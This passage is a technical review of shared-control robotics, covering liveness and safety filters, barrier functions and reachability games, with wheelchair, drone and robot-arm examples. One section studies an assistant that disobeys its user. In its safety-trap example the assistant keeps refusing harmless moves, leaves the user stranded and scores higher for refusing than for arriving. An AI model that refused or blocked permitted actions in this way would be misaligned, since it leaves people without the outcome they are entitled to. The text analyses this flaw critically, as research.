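*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a test in which the filter had to leave the correct switch within reach and stop the robot from moving towards the wrong one. In each of 12 attempts, the operator worked on the correct switch and then deliberately steered towards the wrong one. The robot never operated the wrong switch or touched anything by accident. The filter changed the operator's command in about 8% of eligible control cycles in one arrangement of the equipment and 27% in another. Two attempts were incomplete, both in rounds where the target changed to the other switch partway through. In one of these, the new target was out of the robot's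 reach.

A liveness filter needs a deadline. Without one, a user on an open floor can drive away from the goal for an hour and the chair could still get there afterwards. The filter therefore never has to step in, and the chair may never arrive.

### Ten metres and twenty-five seconds

Take the chair on the open floor again, with 10 metres to go and a top speed of 1 metre per second. Suppose it must arrive within 25 seconds. A robot driving alone needs one second per metre, so the value function is

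V = l − (25 − t)

where l is the distance to the goal and t is the time since the start. At the start V is −15, which means the chair has 15 seconds to spare.

If the user drives directly away from the goal, each second uses up two seconds of spare time, one for driving out and one for driving back. The spare time runs out after 7.5 seconds, when the chair is 17.5 metres from the goal. The robot then takes over, drives straight back and arrives at exactly 25 seconds.

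A constant blend with a human share of 0.3 has the same worst-case arrival time, because in both designs the hostile user contributes 7.5 metres of driving away from the goal and the robot contributes 17.5 metres towards it. The blend combines the two contributions throughout the drive, while the filter applies them one after the other. For any deadline T, the filter gives a hostile user full control for a fraction ½(1 − 10/T) of the time, which is 30% here. This is also the largest human share that a blend could allow and still meet the deadline.

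Users who are less hostile keep control for longer:

| What the user does | User steers until | Arrival with the filter | Arrival with the blend (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the goal | arrival | 10 s | 10 s |
| Lets go of the joystick | 15 s | 25 s | 14.3 s |
| Keeps pushing at right angles to the goal | 15 s | 25 s | 14.3 s |
| Drives straight away | 7.5 s | 25 s | 25 s |

The filter gives the user more control than the blend but less help. If the user lets go of the joystick, the chair stays still for 15 seconds before the filter intervenes, by which time the blended chair would have arrived. The filter therefore suits people who can and want to steer, while the blend suits people whose joystick input is weak or unreliable.

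The two designs also differ when the robot has the wrong goal. Suppose the user wants to reach a lift 7 metres directly behind the chair. With the blend, the robot's share outweighs the user's and the chair never gets there. With the filter, the user reaches the lift in 7 seconds, but half a second later the robot takes control and drives back to the doorway. The user has no authority for the remaining 17.5 seconds. A longer deadline gives the user more time before the robot takes over. With a 60-second deadline, the robot would not have to do so for at least 25 seconds.

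### Taking over early enough

These figures assume that the chair turns round the instant the robot takes over. If the takeover is delayed by half a second, a user who is driving away gets half a metre further, and the chair arrives at 26 seconds, one second late. To keep the guarantee, the filter must act at 7 seconds, while there is still a second to spare.

Momentum also means the robot must take over earlier. Suppose the chair is moving away at full speed and can change its velocity by only 1 metre per second each second. It needs two seconds to stop, turn round and return to the same spot at full speed, so the robot has to take over at 6.5 seconds. A slippery floor also makes the takeover earlier. If slipping wheels could carry the chair up to 0.1 metres per second in the wrong direction, the chair would move away faster under the user and return more slowly under the robot. The latest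 safe takeover would be at 6.25 seconds, even without any delay or momentum.

The delay between computer updates can make a filter miss the goal. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a rocket that had one second to reach a landing area, with commands updated every 0.0005 seconds. When the filter switched at V = 0, this delay was enough to leave the rocket slightly outside the area. The rocket reached the area when the filter switched a little earlier, at V = −0.1.

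### Three filters from one set of permitted inputs

The least restrictive filter replaces the user's command completely at the boundary, but other commands might also keep the goal within reach. Borquez and colleagues work out the full set of them. If V is the value function for reaching a goal by a deadline, the permitted inputs are

- every input the machine can execute, if V < 0
- the inputs for which ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f = 0, if V = 0
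- none, if V > 0

The condition at the boundary means that V stays at zero, even under the worst disturbance. The researchers prove that a controller which always chooses from this set reaches the goal by the deadline. A designer can therefore use the whole set or any part of it, provided that the part always contains at least one input. They build three filters in this way:

| Filter | When it intervenes | What it executes | Main drawback |
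|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | At the boundary | The robot's best command | Abrupt changes and high energy use |
| Smooth least restrictive | At the boundary | The permitted command closest to the original | Still a late intervention |
| Smooth blending | Whenever V is rising too fast | The closest command that slows the rise enough | An optimisation at every step |

On the open floor, the smooth least restrictive filter is no gentler than the ordinary one, because full speed towards the goal is the only command that keeps V at zero. The smooth filter helps on machines where more than one command does this at the boundary.

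Smooth blending is a filter in spite of its name. It requires

∂V/∂t + ∇V · f ≤ −γV

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The less time the chair has to spare, the more slowly the user may use it up. Take γ = 0.5 and a user who drives straight away from the goal. The filter changes nothing for 5.5 seconds, until the chair is 15.5 metres from the goal and has 4 seconds to spare. It then slows the chair gradually. The chair stops after 6.9 seconds, about 16.1 metres away, turns back and arrives just inside the deadline. Meanwhile the user can still steer a little to either side. With γ = 0.1, the filter would intervene from the start and let the user drive away at only half speed. As γ grows, the behaviour approaches that of the smooth least restrictive filter.

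Inside the winning set, the robot's best command always satisfies this condition, because it keeps V constant and the condition allows V to rise. The guarantee holds for any γ ≥ 0, so a designer can tune how early the chair intervenes without recomputing V.

In the rocket simulation, the least restrictive filter produced jerky commands and used a lot of energy. The two smooth filters reduced the jerkiness and energy use but took longer to compute, especially smooth blending. Borquez and colleagues also tested safety versions of the filters on a small wheeled robot that drove at 0.3 metres per second among obstacles. The least restrictive filter made the robot turn as sharply as it could, while smooth blending kept it further from the obstacles. The extra computing time made no practical difference. Borquez and colleagues recommend smooth blending with a high γ.

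None of these tests involved a human operator. The original commands came from a planner, which in the wheeled-robot test was designed to ignore obstacles. This is a fair way to test whether the filter can correct bad commands. But a person may push harder after an override, or let go, and these tests can't show how often that happens.

The two smooth filters also need the gradient of V, which does not exist at a crease. In the researchers' example of a robot heading straight for an obstacle, using the slope from either side of the crease kept the robot safe. They leave a general analysis to future work.

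### Control barrier functions

Computing V is impractical for machines with many state variables. With a *control barrier function*, the designer supplies a simpler function b of the state instead. It is zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The filter then requires

ḃ ≥ −κb

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and κ is a positive number. When b is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. The state therefore never leaves the safe set. As van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, define it, b counts as a control barrier function only if the machine always has some input that meets the condition.

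The filter chooses between the available inputs by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise |u − h|² subject to ḃ ≥ −κb

As before, h is the user's command and u is the executed one. This is a *quadratic program*, because it minimises a squared distance and, for most robot models, the condition is linear in u. Computers can solve such problems in milliseconds.

Suppose a chair is driving towards a wall at speed v, with distance d left. The command u is its acceleration, which can be anything from −1 to 1 metre per second squared. At full braking the chair needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable function is

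b = d − v²/2

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u), and the condition becomes

u ≤ κb/v − 1

If κ = 1 and the chair is moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, the condition allows any acceleration the chair can produce at three metres from the wall. At two metres, the limit is 0.5, so a user who pushes the stick fully forward gets half the acceleration they asked for. At one metre, the chair has to brake at 0.5, and at half a metre it has to brake as hard as it can. A user who is already braking harder than the limit notices nothing. With κ = 10 and the same speed, the filter would not intervene until the chair was less than 0.7 metres from the wall.

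The distance to the wall would not work as a barrier function by itself. It changes at a rate of −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the program would have nothing to adjust. The distance would also still be positive when the chair is 0.4 metres from the wall, where a chair moving at 1 metre per second can no longer stop in time.

The command going into such a program can come from a blending step instead of straight from the joystick. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki et al., 2026) applies barrier conditions after a robot arm's blending step, to catch any unsafe commands that the blend produces. This reduced the time the arm spent violating its safety limits, both in simulation and with people operating the arm in virtual reality.

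### When the conditions conflict

A designer can add more conditions to the same program, but then the program may have no solution. *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems* (Notomista and Cai, 2021) combines a barrier condition with *passivity*, which means the robot never stores energy faster than its inputs supply it. Passivity matters in remote control because signal delays can make the robot and its operator amplify each other's movements.

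Passivity limits the command as well as the robot's state, so the filter adjusts how quickly the command changes. After an intervention, the executed command could stay permanently different from the operator's, so Notomista and Cai add a term that pulls it back towards the operator's command whenever the conditions allow. They prove that the robot is safe and passive if the program has a solution at every moment, but they don't prove that it always does. A robot that stands still can also be safe and passive, so the result doesn't guarantee that it reaches the goal.

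One way to require progress is to add a *control Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the system is from its goal and must keep falling. This can conflict with a barrier. Suppose a chair has stopped in front of a pillar, with the goal directly behind it. The barrier condition forbids any forward movement, but the distance to the goal can fall only if the chair moves forward, so no command satisfies both conditions, even though the chair could drive round the pillar. *Back to Base* (2025) warns that ensuring that a solution exists is especially hard when the machine's inputs have limits and there are disturbances. Its method instead uses a single function for reaching the goal and avoiding failure, then looks for a command close to the original command. Borquez (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, likewise offers a least restrictive filter for safety alone and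 a separate reach-avoid method for robots that must also reach a goal.

Van Wijk and colleagues use a simpler method for liveness, for systems that must keep returning to some region within a time limit T. The designer supplies one backup controller that can reach the region and reserves a time T_b for the return. A barrier condition keeps the system in states from which the backup controller can reach the region within T_b. A clock limits the original controller to T − T_b seconds outside the region, after which the backup takes over.

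For the chair with 25 seconds, setting aside 17.5 seconds for the return would let the user steer for 7.5 seconds, up to 17.5 metres from the goal. Setting aside 12 seconds would let the user steer for 13 seconds, but never further than 12 metres from the goal. The method avoids computing the whole winning set, but it can take control earlier than necessary. With 12 seconds set aside, the backup takes over after 13 seconds even if the chair is 2 metres from the goal and could wait much longer before heading back.

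The researchers tried this on a simulated racing drone that had to see one of seven beacons at least every six seconds. They set aside 2.2 seconds for the backup, which left the racing controller 3.8. The backup took over twice, and the drone still passed both gates.

### Which inputs and disturbances the proofs cover

The filters that replace or correct the human's command can cover every possible input, as long as they control what reaches the motors. The guarantee no longer holds if the user can bypass the filter, for example by dragging the chair with a foot.

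A proof can cover disturbances only up to a set limit. In the braking example, b includes no allowance for a wet floor, so a chair that brakes less well than the model assumes could hit the wall. The drone's model omits wind. The proof by Chaubey and colleagues is broader in this respect, covering arbitrary user inputs and any disturbance within a known bound, for a machine with a known linear model. The user can also pass an obstacle on either side, since the program chooses again at each step.

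The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm, which an operator steered through a maze while it held a peg 19 millimetres wide. The passages were 32 millimetres wide, leaving 6.5 millimetres on each side of the peg. Treating sensor noise, delay and modelling errors together as a disturbance of up to 3 millimetres reduced the usable gap to about 3.5 millimetres. The arm hit nothing in five trials. However, the researchers found the 3-millimetre limit by experiment, and the guarantee would not cover a larger error that their measurements missed.

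Other dangers are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a learned filter that stopped an operator from spilling an open bag of sweets by jerking it upwards. A guarantee from such a filter depends on the accuracy of what it has learned.

### Safety drift

The results so far assume that the robot's controller is reliable. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies what happens when the automation is at fault. Many systems adjust how much they assist according to a measure of the operator, such as workload or trust. But the assistance also changes the operator's behavior, and therefore the measure.

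Suppose a wheelchair's planner is given more control the harder the user pushes the joystick, on the assumption that hard pushing means the user is struggling. If the planner starts steering towards the wrong doorway, the user pushes back. This gives the planner more control when it should have less, so the user pushes harder still.

Uzun and Yildiz analyse a related problem in an aircraft. They measure workload as the square of the pilot's stick command plus the square of its rate of change. A filter keeps workload between an upper and a lower limit. The lower limit is there because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. In an earlier design, they adapted the limits to the aircraft's actual flight. If a fault slowly pushed the aircraft off course, the limits moved with it and the filter kept letting the faulty commands through, a problem they call safety drift.

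Their remedy is to simulate a second, unassisted flight alongside the real one. The workload limits come from the simulated flight, so a fault in the assistance can't change them. A further barrier condition keeps the real flight close to the simulated one. The quadratic program always has a solution because switching the assistance off satisfies every condition.

In a simulated test of the filter, an F-16's pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The test covered four faults, in which the assistance drifted, froze, pushed in the wrong direction or was 35 times too strong. Without the filter, the faults increased the tracking error by 8% to 77% compared with the pilot flying alone. With it, the error ranged from 13% below the pilot-only level to 11% above. The filter also made fault-free assistance less helpful. That assistance reduced the error by 30% without the filter but by only 13%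 with it.

The proof makes strong assumptions about the pilot, who must respond to tracking errors according to a fixed linear formula and be skilled enough to keep the aircraft stable without help. The computer must also know the path the pilot is trying to follow. The model doesn't allow for a pilot who panics, tires or changes their mind, and the test used the formula in place of a human pilot.

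This filter can always switch the automation off, whereas the liveness filter must always be able to override the human. A wheelchair can't guarantee both. If the planner is faulty, switching it off protects the user, but if the user is driving away from the goal, switching it off gives up the guarantee of arrival. The simulated flight can't determine which case applies in a wheelchair, because the simulation depends on the user's intended destination. If the system has the wrong doorway as that destination, it will simulate a user who wants to go there.

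## Proofs in step-by-step models with a finite number of states

Blends and filters both depend on a winning set, which takes a great deal of computation to find when the machine has many state variables. To make this easier, a designer can simplify the model by dividing the floor into cells and time into steps. The chair then has a finite number of states and each player has a finite number of moves, so a computer can find the winning set by going through a list of states instead of solving a differential equation. Models like this also suit tasks that consist of separate decisions, such as stacking cups or choosing a door. The guarantee applies to the real chair only if the chair can make the moves in the model.

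### Working backwards from the goal

Suppose the robot and the human take turns, so that each state records where the chair is and whose turn it is. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the goal in the winning set.
2. Add each state where it is the robot's turn and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each state where it is the human's turn and every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new state qualifies.

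Together, steps 2 and 3 add the states from which the robot has a move that leads to an already added state whatever the human does. They never add forbidden states, such as collisions. The order in which they add states also gives the robot its policy. From each state, the robot moves to one added earlier, so it can't go round in circles.

Computer scientists call the finished set the *attractor* of the goal. According to *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025), the time needed to compute it is proportional to the number of possible moves on the map. The computation is fast for a given map, but maps get large quickly. A chair on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 16 headings and five speeds, has 800,000 states.

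*Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that from any state, one of the two players can win. If a state is outside the attractor and it is the robot's turn, all of the robot's moves lead to states outside it. If it is the human's turn, at least one move does. The human can therefore keep the chair away from the goal forever.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a pit at 0 and the goal at 4. The chair starts in cell 2, and each player moves it one cell per turn. The calculation first adds the goal to the winning set, then cell 3 with the robot to move. It stops there because the robot can only get from cell 2 to cell 3, and the human can then move the chair back. The robot therefore has no guarantee when the two players are equally strong, as on the open floor with a human share of one half.

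If the robot makes two moves for every human move, the winning set covers the whole corridor except the pit, and cell 1 when it is the human's turn.

### A random choice between two commands

On a grid, blending mixes probabilities instead of speeds. At each step, the chair follows the human's command with probability α and the robot's with probability 1 − α. Suppose the human always pushes towards the pit and the robot always steps towards the goal.

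After two steps from cell 2, there are three possibilities. The chair has reached the goal, with probability (1 − α)², or fallen into the pit, with probability α², or returned to cell 2, where the same two-step gamble starts again. The chance that it eventually reaches the goal is therefore

(1 − α)² / ((1 − α)² + α²) = 1/(1 + r²), where r = α/(1 − α)

| Human share α | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of falling into the pit |
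|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.09 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

No strategy does more harm than always pushing towards the pit, because the chance of success rises with every cell closer to the goal. A user who pushes left or right at random does much less harm, and at α = 0.3 reaches the goal 97% of the time.

To keep the risk of falling into the pit to 1%, the human's share must be about 0.09 or less, far below the limit of one half on the open floor. The limit is lower because the human can win several draws in a row, and two at the start are enough to put the chair in the pit. On the open floor, the robot's larger share outweighed the human's at every moment. A longer corridor reduces the risk by giving the draws more time to average out. If the chair starts n cells from both the pit and the goal, its chance of success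 is 1/(1 + rⁿ). At α = 0.3 and six cells, the risk falls to 0.6%.

If the robot's map is wrong and cell 0 is the lift the user wants, a share that limits the risk to 1% also limits the user's chance of reaching it to 1%.

The designer can do better by varying the share from cell to cell. Suppose the robot has full control in cell 1, next to the pit, and the human has a share of α in cells 2 and 3. The chair can then never enter the pit, and for any α below 1 it reaches the goal with probability 1. Against a hostile human this takes 2/(1 − α)² steps on average, which is about four steps at α = 0.3 and 200 at α = 0.9. The user gets much more authority over most of the corridor, but the chair is no longer guaranteed to arrive within a fixed number of steps. And if cell 0 is really the lift, the user can't reach it.

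### A human with a limited number of moves

Another way to weaken the opponent is to limit how often it can act. Suppose the robot drives, but the human can cancel up to k of its steps, each time leaving the chair where it is. The state now has to include the number of cancellations left. Let N(c, k) be the largest number of steps that the chair could need from cell c. After one step, the chair is either one cell further on or in the same cell with one cancellation fewer, so

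N(c, k) = 1 + max{ N(c + 1, k), N(c, k − 1) }

For any cell c before the goal, the solution is N(c, k) = (4 − c) + k. From cell 2 the chair arrives within 2 + k steps, so k cancellations delay it by at most k steps. The delay doesn't depend on when the human uses them, as long as it is before the chair arrives.

If the human can push the chair back a cell instead of just stopping it, each push delays arrival by two steps, and the chair can again end up in the pit. From cell 2, the chair still arrives on the fourth step after one push, but two pushes in a row put it in the pit.

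*Reactive Synthesis For Finite Tasks Under Resource Constraints* (He, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2017) uses a limit of this kind for a robot arm that stacks three cups in a pyramid. The arm may not place the top cup until both lower cups are in position. A person can move the cups up to five times in total, and can make several of those moves while the arm makes one. The arm has an energy budget of 3,000 units. A state records the positions of the cups and gripper, the progress of the task and the human's remaining moves. The program works backwards from the finished pyramid to calculate how much energy the arm needs from each state in the worst case.

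The program took 22 seconds on average to find a strategy. In simulation, the arm completed the pyramid every time despite random human moves. In a run without interference, it used 400 units of energy. In another run, the person took away a lower cup while the arm was carrying the top one. The arm put its cup in the gap and fetched the missing cup for the top, using 775 units. Both totals are low because the human interfered so little, whereas the budget has to cover the worst five moves.

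Some of the same researchers later called the fixed limit "unintuitive and somewhat unrealistic" in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024). With k = 30, after 30 interferences the robot acts as if there will be no more, although that many are a good reason to expect another.

One of their alternatives is a fixed ratio of human to robot moves, as in the two-to-one corridor. Another is a probability that the human stops interfering for good. For example, if each cancellation in the corridor has a 20% chance of being the last, a human who cancels whenever possible does so five times on average, and the chair arrives after an average of seven steps. Any number of cancellations is possible, but the chance of more than 30 is about 0.1%. These models are *stochastic games*, in which two players make choices and chance also affects the result.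 They can also include the robot's failures, such as a grasp that fails 10% of the time.

### A human who does not interfere forever

Sometimes a designer can't justify any particular limit or probability, but can reasonably assume that the human won't block the robot forever. Computer scientists call this a *fairness* assumption. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two states, p and q. The robot needs to get from p to q, but the human decides whether to stay in p or move on. The robot would lose if the human always stayed, but the fairness assumption rules this out, so the robot wins.

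In the corridor, a human who cancels steps but doesn't do so forever can't stop the chair from arriving. But they can delay it for any finite time, so the guarantee has no deadline.

If the human can push the chair backwards, the exact fairness assumption matters. Suppose a wall replaces the pit, and the human lets the chair move on from cell 2 but pushes it back whenever it reaches cell 3. Half of the robot's steps succeed, yet the chair never reaches the goal. Banerjee and colleagues' version of fairness rules this out because it applies to each state separately, so if the chair keeps returning to cell 3, the human must eventually let it continue from there.

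If the pit is put back, no fairness assumption can protect the chair, because two pushes are enough to end the run. Fairness assumptions can restore liveness, but the designer still has to ensure safety in some other way.

Fairness is also a weaker assumption than randomness. A user who chooses between two doors by tossing a coin will sooner or later choose the left door ten times in a row. A fair user has to keep choosing each door from time to time, but may alternate between them and so never choose the same door twice in a row.

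The assumption is easiest to justify for machines. Banerjee and colleagues describe a narrow passage that other robots will eventually leave because they have distant goals. In *Doubly Fair Parity Games* (2023), two robots block a gate from opposite sides, and each has an obstacle-avoidance rule that eventually makes it move aside. A wheelchair user has no such rule, and a user who has seen smoke behind the door has a good reason to block the chair forever.

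### When both players choose at once

In the turn-based games, each player sees the other's last move before choosing, but a user and a robot often act at the same moment. Suppose two doors lead to the goal, and the user can block either one just as the robot chooses which to try. If the robot follows a fixed rule, a user who knows it can block the robot every time. The robot can instead toss a coin to choose, which gets it through half the time whatever the user does. After seven attempts, the chance that it is still outside is less than 1%.

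Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, give a similar example, in which a robot has to enter a green area of a small grid without another robot. Both can move clockwise or anticlockwise. The second robot can counter any predictable strategy, but if the first chooses each direction with positive probability where it matters, it succeeds with probability 1. It can also change these probabilities as it goes, for example by trying one direction more often if it notices that its opponent usually blocks the other, as long as it never drops either direction completely.

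### Changing the human's strategy as little as possible

A guarantee that holds for every possible human can leave a real user with little authority. Another approach starts from how a particular person steers and changes that steering only as much as the task requires. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) developed a method for this in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, and Cubuktepe and colleagues later improved it.

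Both versions use a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. A *randomised strategy* gives the probability of choosing each action a in each state s. If the human's strategy is σ_h and the robot's is σ_r, the blended strategy is

σ(s, a) = α(s)σ_h(s, a) + (1 − α(s))σ_r(s, a)

The human share α(s) can differ from state to state. It can be low in cells where the person is likely to crash, for example, and higher elsewhere. The program then solves this problem:

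minimise the largest |σ(s, a) − σ_h(s, a)| subject to P(goal without a crash) ≥ β

where β is the required chance of success.

Suppose the user in the corridor steps towards the goal 60% of the time and towards the pit 40% of the time, and so reaches the goal with probability 0.69. To raise this to 0.9, the chair has to step towards the goal 75% of the time, so the smallest sufficient change is 15 percentage points in every cell. With a human share of 0.5, the robot's own strategy should be to step towards the goal 90% of the time. If the robot always steps towards the goal, this user's share can be at most 0.625. With a hostile human, the limit would be 0.25.

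The larger share is possible only because the designer knows how the user steers. With a human share of 0.5 and a robot that steps towards the goal 90% of the time, the chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.4 if the user turns out to always push towards the pit.

Jansen and colleagues calculate such a limit for a small abstract example. A human who chooses at random has a 25% chance of ending up in a bad state, but the requirement allows at most 21%. The largest human share that meets it is 0.582.

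For larger models, the original calculation is hard because it multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown chances of success. Jansen and colleagues therefore use a faster method that repairs the strategy gradually, without necessarily finding the smallest change. Cubuktepe and colleagues instead calculate how often they expect the chair to take each action in each state. A program can then quickly check whether a given limit on the change is enough. It starts with a limit of 0.5 and repeatedly halves the range that contains the answer, which gives the smallest change to within 0.001 after ten checks.

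To test the method, the researchers asked five people to steer a simulated wheelchair across an 8 × 8 grid while a robotic vacuum cleaner moved about at random. The chair moved in the commanded direction only 70% of the time. From each person's commands, the researchers estimated a strategy by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from the choices they make. They required a 0.7 chance of reaching the exit without a crash, and reported detailed results for one participant:

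| Strategy in the 2016 test | Chance of reaching the exit safely |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.546 |
| Robot alone | 0.906 |
| Blend | 0.747 |

The blend changed the probability of an action by up to 0.27. When this participant drove again with assistance, the blend corrected most of their deliberately bad decisions. In the 2019 version, with the same human success rate of 0.546, the gradual method needed a change of up to 0.15 and the new one only 0.03. Such a small change can be enough because it affects the chair's actions at every step of the journey.

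Cubuktepe and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that patrolled three areas while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. They varied the required chance of success and the average time allowed for reaching the next area, and measured the largest change to the human's strategy:

| Average time allowed | Change for a 0.7 chance of success | Change for a 0.9 chance of success |
|---|---|---|
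| 80 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 0.598 |

In this test, requiring speed took more authority from the human than requiring reliability did. Cutting the time allowed from 80 to 20 made the change six or seven times as large, whereas raising the required chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 at most roughly doubled it.

Jansen and colleagues state that these guarantees hold only if the user follows the strategy that the researchers estimated beforehand, so they don't cover an adversarial user. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that about 1,060 samples are needed to estimate the human's chance of success to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. The estimate also assumes that every command was an attempt to complete the task, and that the person doesn't change how they steer once the robot starts helping. A required success rate of 0.7 is only an illustration, since few people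 would accept a wheelchair that could fail on three trips in ten.

### Asking the human to cooperate

Sometimes no strategy guarantees the goal in the worst case. In an example from *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024), a person can always move a bin before the robot finishes grasping it, so the robot can't guarantee completing its task. In other cases a strategy exists, but it makes the robot avoid the person. *Let's Collaborate* (2022) describes a robot that builds an arch where a person can't reach it, even if the person wants to help.

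Both papers propose less pessimistic criteria. *Let's Collaborate* uses *regret*, which is how much worse the robot does than it could have done if it had known how the human would act. *Beyond Winning Strategies* uses *admissible* strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every human and better against some. The paper warns that such strategies can be too optimistic about the human.

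In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the robot adapts to the human and asks for help when that isn't enough. Neither knows the other's task. In the main example, a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a 3 × 3 board. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells share a side. The person wants to fill a diagonal. These aims are compatible, because four corner blocks and one in the centre satisfy both. But a robot that keeps trying to build a different arrangement could end up in an endless cycle with the person.

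To avoid this, the researchers compute a *permissive strategy template*, a set of rules that allows many strategies instead of prescribing one. It can contain three kinds of rule:

- never take certain actions
- take certain actions only a finite number of times
- if a situation keeps recurring, keep taking at least one action from a certain group

The robot and the human each have a template. The human's template allows every sequence of moves that fulfils the robot's task. If the human follows this template, every robot strategy that follows the robot's template fulfils the task. The robot can therefore choose at random among the actions its template permits, so if the human blocks one route, the robot will eventually try another when the same situation recurs.

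The robot counts how often the human breaks the second and third kinds of rule. When the frequency exceeds a chosen threshold, the robot asks for a particular move, such as removing the centre block. It also warns the human whenever an action that would break the first kind of rule is available, because a single such action could make the task impossible. The guarantee holds only if the human eventually heeds these requests.

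The block game for a real Franka robot arm had about 7,000 states, and computing the templates took about six seconds. The arm adapted to a person's moves and displayed its requests on a screen. This shows that the method runs on real hardware, but doesn't measure how often people comply with those requests.

The researchers also tested the method in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup, with a program playing the human. This model had about 68,000 states and took about three minutes to compute. Each run ended once the cooks had delivered ten soups, and the researchers ran every setting ten times.

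| Recipes | Robot's recipe | Simulated human's recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3 onions | 3 onions | Both satisfied, with no requests |
| Compatible | At least 2 onions | At most 2 onions | Human always satisfied; robot over 70% of the time, and up to 95% with more frequent requests |
| Incompatible | 3 onions | 2 onions | Each satisfied about half the time at a threshold of 0.07 |

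When their recipes were incompatible, the cooks ended up taking turns, which worked because each only had to keep producing its own soup from time to time. Taking turns would not work for a wheelchair journey to a single destination.

The human here works beside the robot instead of steering it, but the idea could also apply to a wheelchair. A user who can cancel any number of steps can stop the chair from arriving, so the robot would ask them to let go of the joystick. The user could comply if they were pushing by mistake, or refuse if they had seen smoke. The guarantee of arrival would then depend on the user's consent. This makes it weaker, but also less dangerous when the robot has the wrong goal.

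### An assistant that can refuse

A trained guide dog refuses its handler's command to step into a road when a car is coming, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The human leader proposes an action, and the assistant obeys or disobeys. If it disobeys, nothing moves and the human can try again.

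The assistant can tell whether an action reaches the goal, causes harm or does neither. The human can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but can't tell a harmful action from one that does neither. The human scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The assistant scores 1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing a harmless one.

If the game lasts one step, the assistant's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and obey all others. The human's best strategy is to propose an action that reaches the goal, if there is one. If no action does, every proposal gives the human a score of zero, because the assistant blocks the harmful ones. The human can therefore rely on the assistant for safety without knowing which actions are harmful.

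Longer games can contain *safety traps*, which are sets of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. Suppose a wheelchair user comes to two ramps, one leading to the doorway and the other down into a courtyard. The chair can't climb back up from the courtyard, and the only other way out is a flight of steps. Taking the courtyard ramp does no harm in itself, so the assistant obeys. It then refuses every attempt to use the steps, so the user stays safe but never gets out. The assistant scores a point for each refusal, so under these rules it scores higher by staying in the courtyard than by reaching the doorway.

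Hornig and Mirsky argue that if the goal is reachable from the start, optimal play will reach it. The human can keep proposing actions that lead to the goal, and the assistant loses a point each time it refuses one. This argument works once the human can see such an action. But at the top of the ramps, neither choice reaches the goal immediately, and under the rules of the game the human can't tell them apart. A user who chooses at random would end up in the courtyard half the time. So the conclusion seems to require a human who knows more about the map than the game allows.

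The model also assumes that the surroundings don't change and that the assistant never makes a mistake. Hornig and Mirsky point out that an unreliable assistant makes a safety trap especially dangerous. For example, if the assistant fails to stop 1% of harmful commands and a trapped user tries the steps 100 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt gets through.

Hornig and Mirsky count it as an advantage that the assistant doesn't need to know the goal. This makes the assistant simpler to build, and it can't steer the user to the wrong place. But it also can't recognise the left-hand ramp as a mistake. A designer could find the courtyard in advance by working backwards from the doorway, and have the assistant refuse the left-hand ramp as well. The assistant would then need to know the user's goal, and refusing would be wrong if that goal were the courtyard.

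## Proofs that assume a fallible human instead of a hostile one

There are two main objections to modelling the operator as an opponent. First, most operators are trying to help, so planning for hostility wastes their authority and the robot's time. Second, the robot may have the wrong goal, like an assistant that blocks the courtyard ramp when the user wants to be in the courtyard. If the robot is then guaranteed to reach its goal, the user is guaranteed not to get what they want. Some researchers have therefore proved results about people who are imprecise, mistaken or slow, but not hostile.

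### What planning for hostility costs

On the open floor, a chair that must travel 10 metres in 20 seconds can give a hostile human a share of at most 0.25. Suppose the designer assumes that the user never pushes away from the goal, though they may push sideways or let go. At worst, such a user adds nothing to the chair's progress, so the chair approaches the goal at 1 − α metres per second or more, and the largest share doubles to 0.5. If the assumption is wrong and the user pushes straight away from the goal, a chair that gives them a share of 0.5 stands still.

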